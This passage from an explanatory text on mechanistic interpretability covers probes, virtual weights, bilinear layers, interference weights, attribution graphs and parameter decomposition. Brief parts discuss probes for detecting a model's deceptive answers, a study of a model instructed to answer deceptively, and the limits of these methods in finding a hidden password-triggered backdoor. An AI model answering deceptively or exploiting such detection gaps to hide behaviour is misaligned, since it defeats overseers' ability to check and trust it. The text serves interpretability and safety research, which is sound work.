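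A failed probe can also rule out interpretations of the weights, as the tuning curves did for the wave cos(2π*x*). If even the best weighted sum of a layer's activations recovers a quantity badly on a large, representative sample, no unit in the next layer receives that quantity from this layer.

Some purposes require only that information can be decoded from the network. A company can use a probe's score to flag deceptive answers even if the model never uses the probe's direction, as long as the score remains accurate on the inputs the model receives in deployment. But explaining or changing the model's behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the information.

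### A test for use

An analyst can start with the weights. If *W* is the matrix into the next layer, moving the activity by a small step *v* changes the next layer's inputs by *Wv*. In the two-unit example, *W* is (1, −1) and the probe's direction is (1, 1), so *Wv* is zero for a step along the probe's direction, and the next layer can't respond to it. When the next layer has many units, the size of *Wv* means little by itself, but the analyst can compare it with the result for random steps of the same length.

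In a transformer, one matrix isn't enough to show what the network uses, because each block adds its output to a running total that all later blocks receive. The analyst can instead calculate the gradient, which gives the change in the final output for a very small change in each activity. The gradient accounts for every later path, but only for the inputs tested.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe detects are the ones a model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and applied a published truth probe to its activity. They split the activity into thousands of features and ranked these by alignment with the probe and, separately, by the gradient of the model's answer. The top 200 features in each ranking included only 22 in common. The researchers then ablated features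 by subtracting their contribution to the activity. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The changes were also lopsided. In one set of 90, 86 went from "true" to "false", whether or not "false" was correct. The features evidently affect the model's answers, but removing them didn't make it honest.

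The choice of direction for the intervention matters as well, because the best direction for detecting a quantity is often a poor one for changing it. The noise-cancelling example shows why. If Δμ is the difference between the average activities with and without the property, and Σ is now the covariance within each group, the standard linear classifier has the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

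Only unit 1's activity changes with *s*, so Δμ points along (1, 0). The shared noise makes *w* point along (1, −1) instead. If the next layer reads only unit 1, a step along *w* has 71% of the effect of an equally long step along Δμ.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's direction had only 21–64% as much effect on the models' answers as pushing along Δμ. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. An analyst who pushes only along the probe's direction could therefore underestimate how much the network uses a quantity, and should try Δμ too.

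Null results should be read with the same caution. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations along the direction of a probe for the carried digit in addition did not control the answer when compared with random pushes of equal size. The intervention changed only one layer at one position, and the study doesn't conclude that carry information is irrelevant. The model might have used a copy elsewhere, or a different kind of change might have been needed to affect the answer.

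Large pushes can also produce activity that no input would cause. Adding 0.3 to both ReLU units makes both active at once, which never happens naturally. Copying activity from a real run, as Ma and Rui did, reduces this risk.

### Quantities that no weighted sum can recover

Linear probes and the decoders implied by the weights share a limit. Suppose a layer has two activities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 1 or −1, and the analyst wants to know whether they agree. Every linear probe for agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because reversing both signs reverses the probe's output but not the correct label. The outgoing weights can't supply a decoder for agreement either, since each receiving unit gets a weighted sum *px*₁ + *qx*₂.

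The network can still use the information. If two ReLU units receive *x*₁ + *x*₂ and −*x*₁ − *x*₂, their activities sum to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't, so a probe one layer later can distinguish the two cases perfectly. Someone who factored only the first weight matrix would find a simple sum and miss what the network computes from it.

Other quantities lie on curves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the activity of two language models, and numbers arranged in a spiral in others. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the weighted sum that best predicts the day's number, from 1 to 7, explains only 66% of its variance, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 where the circle closes. Two weighted sums, one for each coordinate, locate the day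 exactly, whether they come from probes or from the weights. But neither coordinate represents the day by itself, and moving the activity in a straight line takes it off the circle.

A large gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe suggests a representation of this kind, provided that a control task shows the nonlinear probe isn't computing the answer itself. The gap may also mean that the analyst has chosen an awkward target. Lee and colleagues describe such a case in a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy when decoding whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, but only 62–75% when decoding whether it was black or white. The lower result had looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. A piece's colour depends on whether its owner is the player to move and on which colour that player has, so decoding colour is the same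 kind of problem as testing whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ agree.

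## Reading the weights of a deep network without data

Probes need recorded activity, so their results depend on the inputs used, whereas a network's weights are the same for every input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have therefore looked for ways to read the weights without running the network. Their methods resemble decoder reading because both treat each component as reading some directions and writing others. An encoder is a direction a receiving unit reads. A sending unit's decoders, one for each represented quantity, together make up the direction it writes.

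| | Decoder reading | Weight-based mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed known | Encoders of the receiving units, tuning curves of the sending units | Which tokens, features or directions are the meaningful parts |
| Found | The functions that one layer passes to the next | Which parts affect which others, and how strongly |
| Data needed | Inputs with known values, to measure the tuning curves | None for multiplying or factoring matrices, but usually some for finding features |
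| Coverage | The weights between two layers | One component, a path through several layers, or a whole small network |
| Check | Rebuild the weights and run the network with them | Remove or change a part and compare the effect with the prediction |

### Products of weight matrices

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, which starts a running total called the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the total into logits, one score for each token that could come next, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

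In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that, apart from a rescaling step, layers read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication. If an earlier layer writes with the matrix $W_{out}$ and a later one reads with $W_{in}$, the entries of the product $W_{in}W_{out}$ are virtual weights, the direct linear effects of the earlier layer's units on the later layer's units. This product has the same form as *W* = *ED*, but here the network stores the two factors and the analyst multiplies them. Rotating the residual stream changes both factors but not their product, so the ambiguity about encoders does not affect the virtual weights.

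In a transformer with no layers, the product $W_U W_E$ describes the whole model. Each entry gives the effect of the current token on the score of a possible next token, so a trained model should have a high entry from "Barack" to "Obama".

An attention head adds two more products, one of its query and key matrices and one of its value and output matrices, which determine what it copies from the positions it attends to. With tokens at both ends, these become the query-key and output-value circuits:

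$$W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The query-key and output-value tables each have one row and one column per token. For example, Elhage and colleagues found a head that links an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" to the next token "nes", which helps spell "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The query-key table contains the link from "K" to "Israel", and the output-value table contains the link from "Israel" to "nes".

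Neither table links the current token to the next one, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables, and an analyst can predict them without testing any sentences.

They obtained these results in models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Even there, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each table 2.5 billion entries. An output-value table can be summarised by its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. Positive eigenvalues suggest that a head copies, because tokens then tend to raise their own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. However, a table can lower some tokens' own scores even if all its eigenvalues are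 positive. Elhage and colleagues can look up any entry, but nobody can keep the whole table in mind, so they compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database.

### Singular vectors as directions

Tokens are convenient end points because everyone knows what they stand for. When no such labels are available, an analyst can take directions from the matrix itself. Singular-value decomposition writes the output of a head's combined value and output matrix, for an input *x*, as

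$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x \cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

The head reads along the direction $u_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes along $v_i$. Requiring the $u_i$ to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the $v_i$, removes most of the freedom in choosing encoders and decoders, but the quantities that matter to a network need not lie along perpendicular directions.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to CLIP, a model that places images and written descriptions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. They analysed the last four layers of a version with 16 heads per layer and 64 pairs of directions per head. To label a write direction, they approximated it by a weighted sum of a few concepts from a public dictionary, using CLIP's own text encoder to turn the concepts into vectors. Choosing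 the concepts nearest to the direction gave coherent lists that missed part of its meaning, while choosing each concept to best match the part not yet accounted for gave lists of unrelated items. Their algorithm also matches the remaining part, but favours concepts similar to those it has already chosen. It labelled one direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and another with "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

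The best evidence for these labels comes from editing the weights. In the Waterbirds test, a model must classify birds that appear against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. Gentile and colleagues zeroed the singular values of directions whose labels concerned backgrounds. This raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of images. Zeroing the same number of singular values at random lowered both figures slightly. Other edits helped much less. Suppressing violent and sexual concepts improved retrieval of safe images for unsafe text queries only from 29.3% to 29.5%, and amplifying relevant concepts improved three classification tasks by at most one percentage point.

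Gentile and colleagues also compared the model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The write directions changed little. When they decomposed the difference between the old and new weights, most of the resulting directions had labels that suited the task, such as "alpine flowers" for a flower dataset.

The method needs no images, but it relies on a text encoder trained on captioned images, which few networks have. It also covers only what a head can write. The study left out the query-key matrices, which help determine when the head writes it, and the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinearity prevents us from simply multiplying the matrices together.

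### Layers without the usual nonlinearity

A bilinear layer avoids this obstacle. It multiplies the input by two matrices and then multiplies the results entry by entry, which we write as (*Wx*)⊙(*Vx*). If *w* and *v* are the rows of *W* and *V* for one unit, its output is

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^{\top}Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w v^{\top} + v w^{\top}\right)$$

This is a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For a weighted sum of units, we add their *Q* matrices with the same weights. Because *Q* is symmetric, it has eigenvectors $q_i$ at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output is exactly

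$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

Take a unit with *w* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), which computes *x*₁*x*₂. Its *Q* has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2$$

If each input is 1 or −1, the result is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. No linear probe of *x*₁ and *x*₂ could detect whether they are equal, but here we can read this from the weights. The formula holds for every input.

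In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with bilinear layers. In a classifier of handwritten digits, only a few of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were large. Two of the main eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke in different places. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

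The eigenvectors also revealed a fault that ordinary tests might miss. In a model trained without added noise, they put weight on pixels at the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of samples. Without running the model, Pearce and colleagues used this to design a pattern of edge pixels that made it misclassify digits.

The results for language models depend partly on data, because a middle layer has no output labels. Pearce and colleagues took features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express recorded activity as a sum of a few active features. In a model of children's stories with about 33 million weights, they found a feature that responds when a negation such as "not" occurs with negative sentiment, and then promotes positive words. Its *Q* had one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one. A sentiment feature alone activates both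 eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel, just as *x*₁*x*₂ is zero when *x*₂ is zero. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity.

This was a hand-picked case, but two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million weights, had similarly simple structure. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. But the result is sensitive to the features. In the larger model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

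Replacing the usual nonlinearity raises the loss only slightly at this scale. After the same number of passes through the data, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common choice in large models. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing its nonlinearity during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same further training but kept the nonlinearity.

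But the eigenvectors describe only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of up to four inputs, and a transformer also has attention between them.

### Interference weights

Even when the features at both ends are correct, the virtual weights between them can be misleading. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Suppose a network has to pass five features unchanged through two dimensions. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, like the corners of a pentagon. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is then 1, but the weight between neighbours is cos 72°, or 0.31, and the weight between features further apart is cos 144°, or −0.81.

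If one feature is active with value 1, each of its neighbours gets 0.31. ReLU units with a bias of −0.31 silence the neighbours and reduce the active feature to 0.69, which is a tolerable error. If two features that aren't neighbours are both active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the ReLU sets both to 0, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.31. The network can still do well if such combinations are rare, but someone reading its weights would see strong inhibition between unrelated features.

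Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks of this kind and considered two definitions of interference: the difference between the observed weights and those of an ideal network with enough room for every feature, or the virtual weights that raise the loss or don't affect it. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, training two networks from different random starting points helped to separate useful weights from interference. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

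Interference weights do affect the network on some inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think the weights probably matter less for understanding a model's aims, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

### A language model with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. The model had one layer with four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. To describe its feed-forward layer, they trained a transcoder, a substitute that reproduces the layer's outputs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features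 and logits, including those that pass through attention and those that determine where the heads attend. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of weights in the model.

They measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight *w* into the logit of token *j*, this is

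$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where *s* is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token *j*, and the average runs over the training text. A large weight can have almost no effect if other paths make its target very unlikely. With the source always at 1, a weight of 3 into a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of only 0.1 into a token with probability ½ scores 0.00125, nearly 300 times as much.

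A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers ablate it. For a weight into the logit of token *j*, removing it changes the loss at each position by

$$\log\left(1 - p_j + p_j\,e^{-sw}\right)$$

plus *sw* if *j* is the token that actually comes next. If *w* is positive and *j* never comes next, only the logarithm remains, and it is negative. Removing the weight then lowers the loss, so the weight is harmful.

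Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight is therefore harmful, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second. Reading the highest-scoring token from each path would not have revealed the prediction either. Those tokens were " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for feed-forward, and the model predicted "E" because all three paths gave it a fairly high score.

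Large weights can also mislead when another path offsets their effect. For a feature that responds to line breaks in code, the largest positive inputs from the direct path come from positions in the text, but these positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Reading only the direct path could therefore make the feature seem to depend on where a token stands. The most effective weights were negative ones from whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to most of those tokens.

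Large weights were sometimes helpful. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text pointed to parts of Chinese characters. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so size alone is a poor guide. Effectiveness was a better guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, but the moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights.

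Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss, which was about 3.4, by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has. In a larger random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, although most of them contributed very little. By one estimate, 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, but finding them would require measuring how much each weight helps, which takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model.

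The researchers suspect that a short description would require dividing the model into a different set of parts, and that no better filter would produce one. They list parameter components as one option, but expect similar interference between them.

Both measures also require data. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness over about 537 million tokens, and estimating whether a single weight was helpful could take a billion tokens. The virtual weights can be computed from the model alone, but which of them matter depends on the input distribution.

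### Connections that hold across contexts

*Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), reports more favorable results for large weights. It compares connections in the weights with those active on suitable prompts, and reports that many of the strongest appeared in both. For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to forms of the word "all". Its weights show strong connections from two earlier features, and both connections were active on the prompt "The team completed all".

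This is consistent with the results from the small model. Golimblevskaia and colleagues count a connection as meaningful only if it is an outlier, at least three standard deviations from the average for features and four for tokens. In the small model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about three times as large as the typical weight from "IN" to a logit, so it hardly stood out.

However, even outliers can be misleading. The tokens with the strongest direct connections to the same layer-20 feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. A feature for plant-dwelling insects had a strong connection from a feature for questions and FAQs. The researchers therefore feed each candidate token to the model by itself and keep it only if it activates the feature. This check can reject a connection that may be genuine. For example, one feature that responds to plotting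 code has a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but doesn't respond to those words alone.

After this check, the method could describe 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It worked worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features respond only in specific contexts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues present the agreement between weights and prompts as a qualitative observation, and say they can't guarantee that the connections for "all" appear in every context. It is reasonable to treat an outlying weight as a hypothesis, but not to report it as part of the algorithm without testing it.

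### Tracing one prompt at a time

Many researchers avoid the problem by asking how a model produced one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained transcoders to stand in for the feed-forward layers, ran a prompt, and drew an attribution graph of the active features. The connection from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

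$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight on this prompt, including effects that pass through attention. If two features are never active together, the connection between them never appears in a graph, however large its weight. According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

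For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

They also tried to extend the method beyond single prompts by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. This removed many connections that made no sense, but it ranked some tiny weights very high. It also handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active when the other is. For addition, the researchers got better results by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a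 feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

An attribution graph leaves out much of what the weights contain. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues could explain this in a two-layer model from its query-key circuits.

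The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress, so an ordinary graph for a question about a familiar person doesn't include them. The graph is also incomplete because the transcoders reproduce the layers imperfectly. It represents what they miss as error nodes, which it doesn't explain. In the graph for one disguised request for malicious software, nearly everything at the disguised words was error.

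A graph also may not show the model's own mechanism. With the largest set of transcoders, the substitute for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the output match exactly, but the steps in between may still differ. When they changed a feature's activity, the effects one layer later were similar in the model and its substitute, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers.

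A graph of an ordinary prompt is little help in checking a model for a secret password, because it omits any feature that only the password activates. The model's weights do contain the response to the password. But if the transcoder's training text never included the password, the transcoder may have no feature for it. Even if it does, that feature's virtual weights could look just like interference.

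## Using data to choose the pieces of a weight matrix

The factoring *W* = *ED* splits a weight matrix into one piece per quantity, each a column of encoders multiplied by a row of decoders. Eliasmith and Anderson could settle on one split only by assuming the encoders. Parameter decomposition instead uses data to choose the split. It looks for a set of pieces, called parameter components, that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

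In the worked example with two ReLU units, *W* can be split in either of these ways:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first split passes on *x* and |*x*|, and the second passes on the positive and negative parts of *x*. All four pieces have rank one, meaning that the rows of each are multiples of a single row. When *x* is 0.5, the sending activities are 0.5 and 0. Both pieces of the first split contribute to the receiving units' inputs. In the second split, the piece for the negative part multiplies only the silent unit, so removing it changes nothing. When *x* is negative, the piece for the positive part can be removed instead. The second split needs only one piece at a time while the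 first needs two, so it is the better split under the rule.

This preference depends on the inputs. If *x* is never negative, the second column of *W* has no effect, and the rule can't determine how to divide it. The first piece could equally have the rows (1, 7), (1, 7) and (2, 14), with the last piece adjusted to keep the sum correct. The preference for few pieces is also an assumption about how networks are organised, although it is less specific than a choice of encoders.

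### Learning which components an input needs

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this rule into a training procedure. An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, had used components as large as the whole network and required the analyst to guess how many would be active on each input. The newer method starts by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

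$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each component takes a weighted sum of the sending activities, $v_c \cdot a$, and sends the result along the direction $u_c$. The entries of $v_c$ are therefore decoders and those of $u_c$ are encoders. To handle superposition, the analyst can allow more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

A small additional network for each component then estimates its importance on the current input, a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Its only input is $v_c \cdot a$. To test the estimates, the procedure multiplies each component by

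$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and runs the network with the altered weights. A component with importance 1 always stays intact, and one with importance 0 can keep any fraction of its strength. If the importance is 0.95, the component loses at most 5%.

Training adjusts the components and the importance networks together to reduce four loss terms. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The next two measure how much the output changes when components are randomly removed, one with removals in all layers at once and the other with removals in one layer at a time. The last adds up the importances, each raised to a chosen power. Without that term, training could give every component an importance of 1 and never remove anything.

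Removing a random amount of each component judged unimportant is a stricter test than removing all of them completely. If two components have large effects that cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unimportant. Random removal usually takes more of one than of the other, which exposes their effects.

### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the method on a network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Each feature uses only its own column of the input matrix, so the correct answer is one component per column. Given 20 components, the method used five, each matching a column, and shrank the rest to almost zero. It did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. In both cases the components' directions were correct to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%. The earlier method's components were about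 10% too short.

A second test used the same networks with an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, inserted in the middle. In the smaller network, the method found two components that add up to the identity matrix, and the spare components were again close to zero. The earlier method failed on this network.

The answer was less certain in a network with 100 inputs and only 50 hidden units, which had learned to approximate *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each input. The new method split the input matrix into 100 components, one per input, as the researchers expected. They had not known what to expect for the output matrix. The earlier method had split it into about 100 components, one per input, but the new method found 50 that were all active together, effectively one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. When the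 penalty on importance was increased, the new method also split the output matrix into about 100 components, but matched the network's output less closely.

The 50 components also show a limit of using data this way. Because they are always needed together, there is no reason to prefer one way of dividing them over another, so the analyst has the same freedom within such a group as with the matrix *M*. The researchers note that the individual directions needn't mean anything. The method also worked on versions of this network with two and three layers, but those results were sensitive to the random starting values.

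### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a revised method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on general text. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices but not the embedding and unembedding matrices. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components stayed in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text.

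The main change is a search for the most damaging removals. Random removals rarely include the worst combination, and in a larger network the researchers found that decompositions trained only with random removals could fail badly under such a search. The new method, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition, adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, then trains the components to withstand those removals.

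The search helps rule out a decomposition that only memorises the data. For every training input, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that input, then add a final component to make the sum correct. If all the other components were switched off for each input, the outputs would match perfectly, even though the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. Leaving some of the supposedly unimportant components switched on reveals that the decomposition has only memorised the data.

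Another change keeps the sum exact. The leftover in each matrix,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

counts as an extra component whose importance is always zero. The network must therefore give nearly the same output whether Δ is present, absent or partly removed, and a separate loss term keeps it small. In the 2003 method, a leftover was something for the analyst to inspect afterwards. Here the training procedure tests whether it matters.

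The last new loss term discourages components that do two unrelated jobs. It multiplies the number of times a component is needed by the logarithm of one plus that number. A component needed eight times adds 8 log₂ 9, or 25.4, to the term, while two components needed four times each add a total of 18.6. Splitting the component therefore reduces the term, even though the total number of uses is the same. The full loss has five terms because this method combines the two random-removal terms into one.

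The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the components present and Δ removed, the loss was 2.72. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its original training. The decomposition was much less robust to the adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in output probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant components matter a great deal. The researchers want the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an unlimited search could add up many tiny interference effects that rarely matter in practice.

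To test whether components respond to coherent kinds of text, they gave a language model several examples on which a component was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing. After they ignored importances below 0.1, the components scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders and better than features from transcoders trained on the model's final output. The test measures how recognisable the examples are, not whether a description of the component is correct.

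Some components also span multiple attention heads. One query component and one key component, both important at more than 96% of positions, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced that attention. The usual approach of examining heads one by one would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

### A pronoun and a bracket

For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 components needed for this prediction. Of the two strongest paths, one carries information associated with women from "princess" to the next position through the last attention layer, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. Removing a single attention component from the first path changed the model's top prediction to "his".

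A simpler search, which removed all the unselected components together, kept only six. On their own, these gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But adversarial removals, which could leave other components partly active, reduced the probability to less than 0.0005. The six components are enough to produce the word when all the others are absent, but they don't explain how the model produces it when other components make different words more likely. The larger set is also incomplete, since the same test reduced its probability for "her" to 0.443. When "prince" replaced "princess", 95 of the 150 components reappeared at the same positions.

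In the second case, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing two feed-forward components reduced this to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely, so the components seem to help select the type of bracket. Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the opening bracket. The two layers work partly in sequence, because what arrives in the second layer helps the third layer search for an opening symbol.

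This case also shows how a common test can mislead. Removing the selected second-layer attention outputs from the full model reduced the probability to 0.015. But when the researchers first removed every component outside the selected set, removing the same outputs left the probability near 1. From this second result alone, they would have wrongly concluded that those outputs didn't matter.

### An edit by hand

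If a component has a clear role, an engineer should be able to edit it without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

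The researchers compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, low-rank adaptation disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model has a few specialised components. The experiment shows that the component's two directions can be changed separately with a predictable effect, which supports the reading of that component. It doesn't yet show that this is a better way to edit models.

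### Costs and repeatability

The method takes a lot of computation even at this scale. A single transformer now estimates all the importances from the activities of every layer. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has interpreted this second network, and it can use later words when estimating importances at an earlier position. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original training, but each training step required several passes through the model. Analysts still have to tune the penalties and learning rates.

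The circuits are also incomplete because their connections measure how strongly one component affects another on a particular prompt but don't give the function that relates them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's output.

A second run of the decomposition does not produce the same components. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random starting values and used cosine similarity to match each component to the most similar one from another run.

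| Parts compared between runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions that components write | 0.48 |
| Directions that components read | 0.52 |
| Whole rank-one components | 0.28 |
| Whole components before training | 0.01 |
| Features of ordinary transcoders | 0.81 |

The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but much less than one might expect from the toy results. The researchers doubt that a network must have only one correct decomposition, and several different ones may describe it equally well. An analyst should therefore check that a conclusion about a circuit holds in more than one run before attributing it to the weights.

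The number of components in regular use is more stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. The components themselves may still change even when their number is stable.

The decomposition also depends on the training text, as transcoders do. If a password never appears in that text, the weights that respond to it are still in the components or in Δ, but they may not have a component of their own, and the estimated importances could be wrong when the password appears.

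### Training with most weights at zero

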